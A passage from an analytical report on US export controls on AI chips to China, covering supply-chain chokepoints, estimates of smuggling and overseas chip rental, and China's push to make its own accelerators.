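EUV lithography is the clearest chokepoint. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese factory, so continuing to withhold them doesn't reduce its existing sales. Clayton and colleagues (2025) add that the threat to withhold them works only as long as China can't buy or build a close substitute. SMIC's older machines are only a partial substitute.

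Whether fabrication is a chokepoint depends on how one defines the market. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That is below Fishman's 90 percent, but that share covers a market that includes simple chips many factories can make. Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent in the same ranking, as 蘇 reports. SMIC's revenue grew by 20 percent in the quarter, but much of the growth came from parts for PCs, supporting chips for AI servers and ordinary memory, so it doesn't show that SMIC can replace TSMC for AI processors.

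HBM qualifies as a chokepoint only if allies cooperate. The United States directly controls only Micron's 18 percent share, and withholding that alone would raise Chinese buyers' costs by about 4 percent at a σ of 6, or 22 percent at a σ of 2. With South Korea's cooperation, it can withhold almost the entire supply. Which of the two Korean firms is larger hardly matters here, although their ranking is changing fast. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export data that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

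The case for calling chip packaging a chokepoint is weak. Capacity was short in 2023 and 2024, but that kind of shortage can disappear when firms build more. Packaging needs less exotic equipment than printing the chips does, and several companies outside Taiwan offer it, including Chinese ones, though it may be hard to get enough of the best kind.

The three largest firms sell about three quarters of design software. *Rethinking Export Controls* (Mark Dallas, 2024) cites a 2021 figure of more than 90 percent, which also counts other software based on American technology. The choice of definition matters because, at a σ of 2, a controlled share of 75 percent quadruples the cost of foreign supply, while a share of 90 percent multiplies it by ten.

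Pirated software is a poor substitute for licensed software when designing the newest chips. Dallas explains that chip factories update the files describing what their production lines can do, sometimes every month, and check the software licence each time. A designer using a pirated copy would have to steal a new version and redo the work after each update.

Accelerators are a weaker chokepoint than the machines and memory needed to make them, though they are the most visible target of the controls. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent, and other American firms sell much of the rest. But these are shares of world sales, and China also has its own accelerators, such as Huawei's. China can use a larger number of weaker chips, while a factory can't get the same result by replacing one EUV machine with several ordinary ones.

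Only EUV lithography passes all three tests without much qualification, and the United States doesn't own it. Advanced fabrication and HBM also pass if Taiwan and South Korea take part. American leverage over these inputs therefore depends on a coalition, and a single member could remove most of it by resuming sales.

### What the maps leave out

A network map is more useful for finding obscure chokepoints, such as a chemical or machine part that only one firm makes, than for identifying well-known ones, such as ASML's position as the only seller of EUV machines. But the obscure links are also the ones a map is most likely to miss.

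Köse and colleagues built theirs, which covers more than 1,300 firms, by using a language model to identify business relationships on archived web pages where chip companies mention one another. They checked the model against pages labelled by hand. It was right 88.4 percent of the time when it identified a relationship, but it found only 70.4 percent of the pages that described one.

Many business relationships never appear on a website. Köse and colleagues compared their map of supply links with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. For the 493 companies in both, the map has 1,692 links and S&P has 3,031. Only 380 links are in both, about 22 percent of those on the map.

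The overlap between the two sources gives a rough estimate of the total number of supply links among these companies, using the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the sources had found links independently, the total would be about 13,500, of which the map has 13 percent and S&P 22 percent. Both sources probably favour well-publicised links, which would make the true number higher, while any false links in either source would make it lower.

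Gaps of this size can make a map show chokepoints that don't exist. Suppose many factories each buy a chemical from two suppliers, and the map has a 70 percent chance of including each link. Of the factories shown with at least one supplier, 46 percent would seem to have only one. If the chance were 25 percent, 86 percent would. Missing links can also hide a real chokepoint, if several apparently independent suppliers all buy from the same firm and the map omits it.

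The map can miss even a large firm. TSMC was absent from the web archive for technical reasons, and Köse and colleagues had to add it from its own press releases and news pages. The map also gives no quantities, so a trial order looks the same as a contract worth billions. The number of links it shows between American and Chinese firms fell sharply in 2024 and 2025. Köse and colleagues attribute this to trade tensions and export controls, but some of those firms may have just stopped advertising the relationship. A chokepoint that appears only on such a map is worth investigating, but a government should talk to the buyers before relying on it.

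### Dallas's objection to thinking in chains

Dallas, a professor at Union College, questions whether even accurate market shares measure the right thing. He argues that a high share gives power only if production runs in a straight line from the restricted input to the final product and the target needs that product to reach its goal. Otherwise, the target can redesign the product or reach its goal another way. Dallas calls inputs that seem indispensable but can be bypassed "mirage" chokepoints.

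One of his examples is Huawei's 5G base stations. Analysts have suggested that Huawei could redesign the hardware and software to work with older chips, so a ban on advanced chips may threaten the base stations less than it seems to. Tesla similarly rewrote its software within weeks during the pandemic shortage so that its cars could use chips that were easier to get.

Dallas also compares two Chinese companies that depended on products dominated by American suppliers. Huawei designed its own chips with American software, which the suppliers could switch off remotely, and its revenue fell 29 percent in 2021. SMIC used American machines that were already in its factories. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, partly because Chinese customers that had lost foreign suppliers turned to it.

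The comparison shows that similar market shares can go with very different results. It is weaker evidence that the type of product caused the difference, because Huawei also lost access to TSMC's factories and Google's phone services. In Dallas's view, SMIC's longer-term position was worse because it could not buy the newest machines.

He does accept that some chokepoints are real, and gives the example of Google's Android, which ran on 78 percent of mobile devices in China. Huawei struggled to replace it because so many apps and users depended on it. But in October 2024, about five years after the American restrictions began, Huawei released a phone operating system without Android's code. Android was hard to replace in the short term, as Fishman's test requires, but much easier to replace over several years.

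The objection is strongest for products such as phones and base stations, which engineers can design in many ways. It is weaker for training large AI models, which takes a great deal of computing power however engineers arrange it. A developer with worse chips needs more of them, along with more electricity and more work to connect them.

Even so, a developer needs only access to the chips. Dallas pointed out in 2024 that Chinese companies could train models in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule targets this gap. Under Fishman's substitution test, applied to computing power instead of chips, the closest substitute for a banned Nvidia accelerator in Shanghai is the same accelerator in Malaysia.

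## Rerouting through third countries and rented computing

A ban removes one link from a supply network, but resellers in other countries and rented data centres offer other paths to the same chips. The capacity and cost of these paths determine how much of the lost supply they replace.

### How rerouting reduces leverage

A path can carry no more than its lowest-capacity link. Suppose three resellers can each move 20 servers a month, but all of them buy from one manufacturer that can spare only 30 a month, so together they move 30. Closing one reseller doesn't reduce the flow, because the other two can still handle 40, but stopping the manufacturer's sales to resellers ends it. More generally, under the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity that must be removed to disconnect them.

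The recovered share, R, is the part of the lost supply that the target gets back:

R = supply obtained by other paths ÷ supply the control cut off

Rerouted goods usually cost more, and the extra cost is also a loss to the target. If a buyer gains g from each unit at the normal price and pays c extra for each rerouted unit, then:

leverage left ÷ original leverage = (1 − R) + R × c/g

Suppose a ban stops 100 units of computing power, each worth twice its price to the buyer, so the buyer's net gain per unit, g, equals the price. Buyers can rent 40 units abroad for 10 percent extra and get 30 through intermediaries for 75 percent extra. The replaced share, R, is then 70 percent and the average extra cost is 38 percent, so the controller keeps about 57 percent of its leverage. A government pursuing denial would care more about the 70 units that buyers still obtained.

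The remaining leverage would probably be lower in practice, because the target can use the rerouted chips for its most valuable projects and go without the chips it values least. Some of the extra cost also goes to Chinese resellers and stays in China.

### Gaps between countries' trade statistics

Researchers look for rerouting by comparing one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, a method known as mirror statistics. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

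Such a gap can arise because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap is good evidence that servers reach China indirectly, but not that anyone broke the law, because the trade code also covers ordinary servers that need no licence.

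Prices help to separate accelerator servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. One case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a manufacturer's price of about $250,000 for eight accelerators, and resellers can charge 1.5 to 2 times as much. The average therefore fits accelerator servers and is far too high for ordinary ones. It is a less reliable guide to how many of the servers hold AI chips, because a few rack-sized systems costing millions of dollars each would raise it a lot.

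Chinese and Malaysian trade records show a second gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports there, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Some of the difference could be innocent. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, notes that UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so Malaysia might have recorded some of these servers as exports to Hong Kong.

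Trade between Taiwan and Malaysia is harder to interpret. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, soon after Washington tightened its rules. But Malaysia was also building its own data centres, and the trade heading covers everything from laptops to AI servers.

Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover much less. *Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. Together, these are worth about half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only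 chips named in the documents.

### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, excluding the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The estimate first appeared in November 2026 in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). The firm tracks where AI chips are made and where they go, and it consistently finds that more leave the producing countries than appear to have been installed in data centres outside China.

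Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimates that 1.5 gigawatts could power as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. The number is probably lower, because servers also need power for cooling and their other parts. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers in one alleged smuggling case would need more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, so each chip would need at least 1.25 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips.

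SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this estimate, so outsiders can't check most of it, and the company has a commercial interest in striking findings. Delays could also distort the estimate. If chips take three months to get from the factory to a working data centre, three months of world output will always seem to be missing. SemiAnalysis may allow for this, but its public articles don't show how.

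The public trade statistics support only part of the total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade for 2026 in these statistics. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that is about 220,000 chips, or 275 megawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or private data. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and Asian trade figures would not show them.

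Delay is also a problem in audits of single companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. As Grunewald recounts, Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but two of the eight data-centre operators it listed as visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

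Electricity is a more convincing check. The servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts, reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok. All of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred megawatts of capacity, so a new customer could hardly have used that many servers there.

Researchers have also found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These traces are evidence that the chips were used by a developer, who could have rented them abroad.

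### Estimates from court cases and sellers

Epoch AI, a research institute, made two estimates of smuggling up to the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which has the same processor as the H200.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from prosecutions and investigative journalism, totaling nearly 300,000 H100e. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected cases. For example, if 200,000 H100e of the allegations were true, the estimate would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at a rate of 10 percent. Epoch AI considered rates across that range and got a median of 530,000 H100e.

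The second estimate starts from sellers in China, where reselling the chips is legal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the amount each might sell, added chips that buyers had arranged to import themselves, and got a median of 700,000 H100e. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

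Two earlier estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, covers 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the chip counts.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
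| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of their method. SemiAnalysis used different data. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate, the total would have reached about 710,000 chips by mid-November 2026. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.2 million is about 70 percent higher, well within the uncertainty.

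Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in the allegations. One is Megaspeed, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the company's missing chips reached China. The other involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the servers did.

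Grunewald cites a later article in The Information, which reported that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The article relied on two people who know her. That is more than the 157,000 chips in all of Epoch AI's listed cases, although the two figures may include some of the same shipments.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the chips had been smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules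 and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Nvidia had good reason to deny smuggling, so the admission is strong evidence that it happens, though not of its scale.

### What other countries exported instead

Rerouting can also be legal. If American controls bar a firm from selling a machine to China, a Japanese or European firm may sell a similar one. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested for such substitution using monthly exports under 32 trade codes from January 2017 to August 2024. They examined four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023, comparing exports of the affected products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries.

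American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but other producing countries' equipment exports rose by an average of 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. EU equipment exports to China rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell. The rise in equipment exports became clear after about eight months and lasted. Other countries' chip exports rose at first and then fell below the expected level.

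The finding on equipment probably exaggerates the effect of the controls. The method can account for changes in China's overall demand, but not for changes in its demand for chipmaking machines alone. China was building many chip factories in those years under plans that predated most of the controls. If American equipment exports didn't fall much, the extra European and Japanese machines can't all have been replacements for American ones. Chinese factories also had a reason to buy early, because Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023.

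In the Hitotsubashi University discussion paper *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024) found no overall fall even in direct American sales. They matched the control list to detailed American trade codes and studied monthly exports from 2017 to 2021. Exports of controlled products to China stayed level or rose relative to exports to other countries, except for controlled transport equipment.

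Their data end before the October 2022 rule, so the result doesn't show that the AI chip controls failed. The controls in that period were narrow. Even in 2022, only 0.72 percent of American exports to China were shipped under a BIS licence. China's own tariffs, which applied to far more goods, did reduce American exports.

Washington can sometimes stop rerouting through third countries by extending its law to foreign-made goods. Deseatnicov and colleagues cite research showing that Japan's exports to China under the trade code that includes mobile phones fell markedly after the United States tightened its foreign direct product rule in August 2020. The fall in Taiwan's exports in the European study fits the same pattern, since Taiwan's chip industry depends heavily on American technology.

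### Chips that reach Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a broader coalition, including the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, restricted chip sales to it. Their chips have continued to turn up in Russian missiles and drones. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on smuggling to both Russia and China. Bonnet and colleagues cite studies of earlier sanctions, on Iran in 2010 and Russia in 2014, which found that rerouted trade reduced the damage.

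The comparison has limits. A missile needs few chips, many of them cheap and sold worldwide, so small parcels can keep a production line going. A large AI cluster needs tens of thousands of accelerators in heavy servers, plus a data centre and enough electricity to run them. Russia's experience makes it unlikely that any coalition can stop small flows of chips. It is much weaker evidence that a country could smuggle in enough computing power to keep up in AI, although the Chinese estimates suggest that smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of accelerators over two years.

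### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, renting computing power abroad was generally legal, so the people involved had little reason to hide it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan says that many chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

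The total amount of computing power China rents is uncertain because cloud companies don't publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is roughly all the computing power available to rent worldwide, minus what the leading American AI developers use, so it is a ceiling on what China could rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, and cites ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million.

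Epoch AI's account implies that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 rented gives about 2.5 million, slightly more than half of it smuggled or rented. Grunewald puts that share at almost half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million from the demand side, close to a colleague's separate count of supply.

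The recovered share also depends on how much computing power China would have had without controls, which nobody knows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, including chips it made itself. King puts total sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If China would otherwise have had 15 percent of that, or 3 million, the controls cut off 1.8 million and rerouting recovered 74 percent of the loss. If China would have had 25 percent, rerouting recovered only 35 percent of the loss. Both calculations assume the controls didn't change how many chips China made.

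Besides smuggling chips or renting computing power, Chinese companies could buy chips through their overseas subsidiaries. Some may have done so after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. A supply-chain source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). About a year after enforcement stopped, BIS said in guidance that such sales had needed a licence since 2023.

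Renting chips to Chinese developers leaves the United States with more leverage than smuggling does. Patel and colleagues argue that the United States could cut off rented chips almost instantly and can monitor what Chinese developers do with them, while American companies keep the profits. Once a smuggled server is running in China, Washington can't easily take it back. A government that wants to bargain might therefore prefer to leave renting legal and threaten to stop it. But if its goal is to deny China computing power, a rented chip undermines that goal as much as a smuggled one while it runs.

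### What happens when a path closes

Closing a legal path can push part of the demand into smuggling. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Epoch AI. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s in little more than a year before the restriction, so the reported smuggling equaled about a quarter of the lost imports' monthly value. The share of demand that shifted to smuggling would be higher if some sales went unreported, and lower if some of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

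Prices in China suggest that a determined buyer could still get restricted chips. Resale prices of up to twice the manufacturer's would make a large cluster much more expensive, but not impossible. Older chips were less scarce. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* recounts that the *Financial Times* once found small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. The A100 has been restricted since 2022, but some of those chips would have arrived before the ban.

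The November 2026 rule is too recent for trade data to show its effect. But it puts pressure on the few companies that build AI servers, which many rerouting paths depend on. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that they can't ship servers already on order. Blocking shipments at the server makers could stop more chips than pursuing resellers one at a time.

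Demand could also move to the United States. Tan warned before the rule that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. Export rules don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identifies two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let BIS control renting both in the United States and abroad.

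Suppose the controller in the earlier example closes the rental path, and intermediaries then find another 20 units, but at 95 percent above the normal price. The recovered share falls from 70 to 50 percent, and the controller's leverage rises from about 57 to 92 percent of the original. Half the computing power still gets through, but the buyers gain little from it because they pay so much. Closing paths may therefore be more useful to a government that wants to bargain than to one that wants to deny China computing power.

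That gain may not last. Tan points out that Washington can cut off rented computing only once, and that doing so gives China another reason to make its own chips.

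## Domestic substitution and how long the leverage lasts

A country that makes its own accelerators has less to lose from a ban on foreign ones, and every ban or threat of one gives countries that rely on imports a reason to start making their own. A country that imposes export controls can therefore lose leverage by using it. How fast that happens depends on how good the domestic accelerators become, and how soon.

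### Why a target pays for a worse product

In their theory of coercion, Clayton and colleagues also work out the best defence against it. Each government first decides whether to subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict its firms' use of the controller's product, and the controller then makes its demands. Clayton and colleagues use the term "anti-coercion policy" for measures meant to weaken those demands.

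Suppose China's whole cloud industry, like the cloud company in the earlier example, earns 100 with American accelerators and 60 without them. A controller that demands as much as it can takes 40 and leaves China with 60. If Beijing spends 10 on a chip programme, earnings without American accelerators rise to 85. Earnings with them fall to 95, because the programme also moves some users to worse chips. The controller can then take only 10, and China keeps 85, or 75 after paying for the programme.

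| | China keeps | Controller gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip programme, unlimited demands | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Chip programme, unlimited demands | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| No chip programme, demands capped at 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

China gains from the programme even though it wastes 15. But if the controller promised never to take more than 20, China would keep 80 without a programme and have no reason to start one. Both sides would be better off, so Clayton and colleagues conclude that a controller can preserve its power by committing to restraint, for example through an international organisation. This works only if the target believes the promise, and Washington has changed its licensing policy for China so often since 2022 that Beijing would have good reason to doubt one.

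Scale strengthens the defence in Clayton and colleagues' basic model, which is about payment systems that work better the more banks use them. The home system's productivity is proportional to its total domestic use raised to a small power. If that power were 0.1, a tenfold increase in use would make the system 26 percent more productive. A single bank ignores this benefit to others when it chooses a system, so the government has a reason to subsidise the home one.

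In this model, every country ends up subsidising its own system and restricting the controller's as much as possible. The world then has many small systems instead of one large one, and every country is worse off than it would be without coercion or defence.

### Do chips behave like payment systems?

Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, and their complaints help Nvidia improve both the chips and the software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) describes how Chinese developers could help Huawei improve in the same way, now that export controls are pushing them towards its Ascend chips. This process has only just begun. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back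 to Nvidia.

High fixed costs also favour scale, because a new chip costs about as much to design whether the company sells a thousand or a million. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, based its case against the controls on this point in *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023). It argued that the sales US firms lost in China would give Chinese firms the volume to cut prices and pay for their next generation of chips.

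In the model, each country makes its home alternative entirely from local resources. That fits a payment system, which needs little that a country can't provide for itself, but an advanced chip needs foreign machines and memory. No amount of money from Beijing will get SMIC an EUV machine, so a subsidy buys less than the model implies.

The model's controller also wants concessions, so it values its customers. A controller that wants only to deny China computing power doesn't need customers to win concessions, so selling chips makes sense for it only if the sales delay China's own chips by enough to make up for the computing power they provide.

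The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that American chip sales to China would not reduce Huawei's sales, because controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei from meeting demand and Beijing would reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever America sold. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each additional Nvidia chip adds to China's total computing power. This argument will weaken once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell. The computing power at stake is large. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated that relaxing the limits could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

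Part of this dispute is about what a government should value. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, presents a model in which the United States has no reason to restrict technology if it cares only about consumption. If it also values its technological lead over China, controls can be worth their cost.

Beijing already does much of what the theory of defence recommends. In May 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the firms waited for clearance from Chinese regulators, according to Forkast. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* that the Chinese government has also pushed data centres to use domestic chips.

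China's ambition to replace foreign chip technology predates the controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that reducing dependence on foreign chip equipment was official Chinese policy before the American restrictions of April 2018 on the telecoms company ZTE. But China's cloud companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips before the chip controls. Nvidia then had about 90 percent of China's market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

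### What happened when Washington listed Chinese firms

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They collected every addition of a Chinese organisation to three US export control lists, including the Entity List. They then matched these with a database of supply links and found 92 listed firms with known suppliers.

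They then compared American firms that sold to a listed company with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but not to a listed company. Each comparison covered three years before and after the listing. The two groups' dealings with Chinese customers had followed similar paths before the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the later differences.

American suppliers stopped selling to the listed firms, as Washington intended, but they also withdrew from other Chinese customers. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese firms and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that suppliers withdrew because they feared further controls and worried that other Chinese customers would pass goods on to listed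 firms.

The suppliers did not replace these customers over the next three years. They gained no significant number of customers at home, and customers in Europe or allied Asian countries did not make up a larger share of the total. Investors expected this to be costly. In 250 cases involving 156 suppliers, share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The loss in market value averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profits, employment and bank lending also fell.

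Listed Chinese firms, by contrast, formed new links with Chinese suppliers. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more lithography machines to listed firms until the Dutch government restricted its exports several years later.

This supports the theory of defence, but the data show only the number of relationships, and a new Chinese supplier may provide worse parts, or very few. Most of the listed firms were in telecoms, transport and electronics, and the share-price data end in 2022, so the study is weak evidence about accelerators. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites similar evidence from a study that found more high-quality innovation at Chinese technology firms after American controls between 2007 and 2019. But those firms may have innovated more on average without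 catching up in the products they had lost access to.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes a major shift towards Chinese chips to the controls of 2022 and 2023. The shift was clearest in older, simpler chips, which the controls restrict least and Chinese factories can most easily make. China now has about half the world's capacity to produce them.

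### Lost sales and research budgets

If American firms lose Chinese customers, they may have less to spend on research, and their technological lead could shrink. Estimates of this damage seem to conflict.

| Study | Event | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Listings of Chinese firms, 2010–2022 | Market value of US suppliers | $130 billion lower |
| ITIF | Hypothetical end to all US chip sales to China | First-year sales | $77 billion lower |
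| CSIS | October 2022 controls | Research spending over two years | Up 68% at affected firms, 27% at others |

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimates that a complete break with China would reduce American chip firms' sales by about $77 billion, since China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024 and American firms supplied 50.7 percent of them. These firms spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, and ITIF assumes that this share stays the same, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion. In its mildest scenario, in which only listed Chinese firms lose access, sales fall by about $8 billion.

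The $77 billion therefore includes memory for phones and sensors for cars, most of which the United States still allows firms to sell. ITIF also assumes that American companies can't sell the chips to anyone else. That assumption fits what Crosignani and colleagues found for earlier listings, but it doesn't fit today's accelerators, which customers elsewhere are waiting to buy.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each round of controls, and finds no substantial evidence of harm. However, the firms affected by the October 2022 controls also gained the most from the AI boom. A firm that gains more from American data centres than it loses in Chinese sales can increase its research budget and still spend less than it would have without the controls. CSIS names the boom and government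 subsidies as possible explanations for this result.

The 2019 restrictions on Huawei are a fairer test, because they came years before the AI boom. Research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected firms. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital investment, although suppliers cut jobs. So far, the controls seem to have cost American firms money without reducing their investment in new technology.

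In ITIF's model, South Korean firms would take about $21 billion of the lost American sales, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. ITIF divided the sales according to each country's market share in 2022, so the model leaves out any learning by Chinese firms. It still supports an argument in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate with one of the New York Fed researchers, that the bigger danger to American firms is foreign competitors filling the gap, and that the remedy is to get allies to adopt the same controls.

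### How many accelerators China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips that are each far more powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

The growth is still impressive. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei planned in 2025 to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies the following year. Dies are the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. If each chip takes two, as the current ones do, that was enough for only about 800,000 chips.

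Much of the 2026 output, however, depends on memory that Huawei will struggle to replace.

| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

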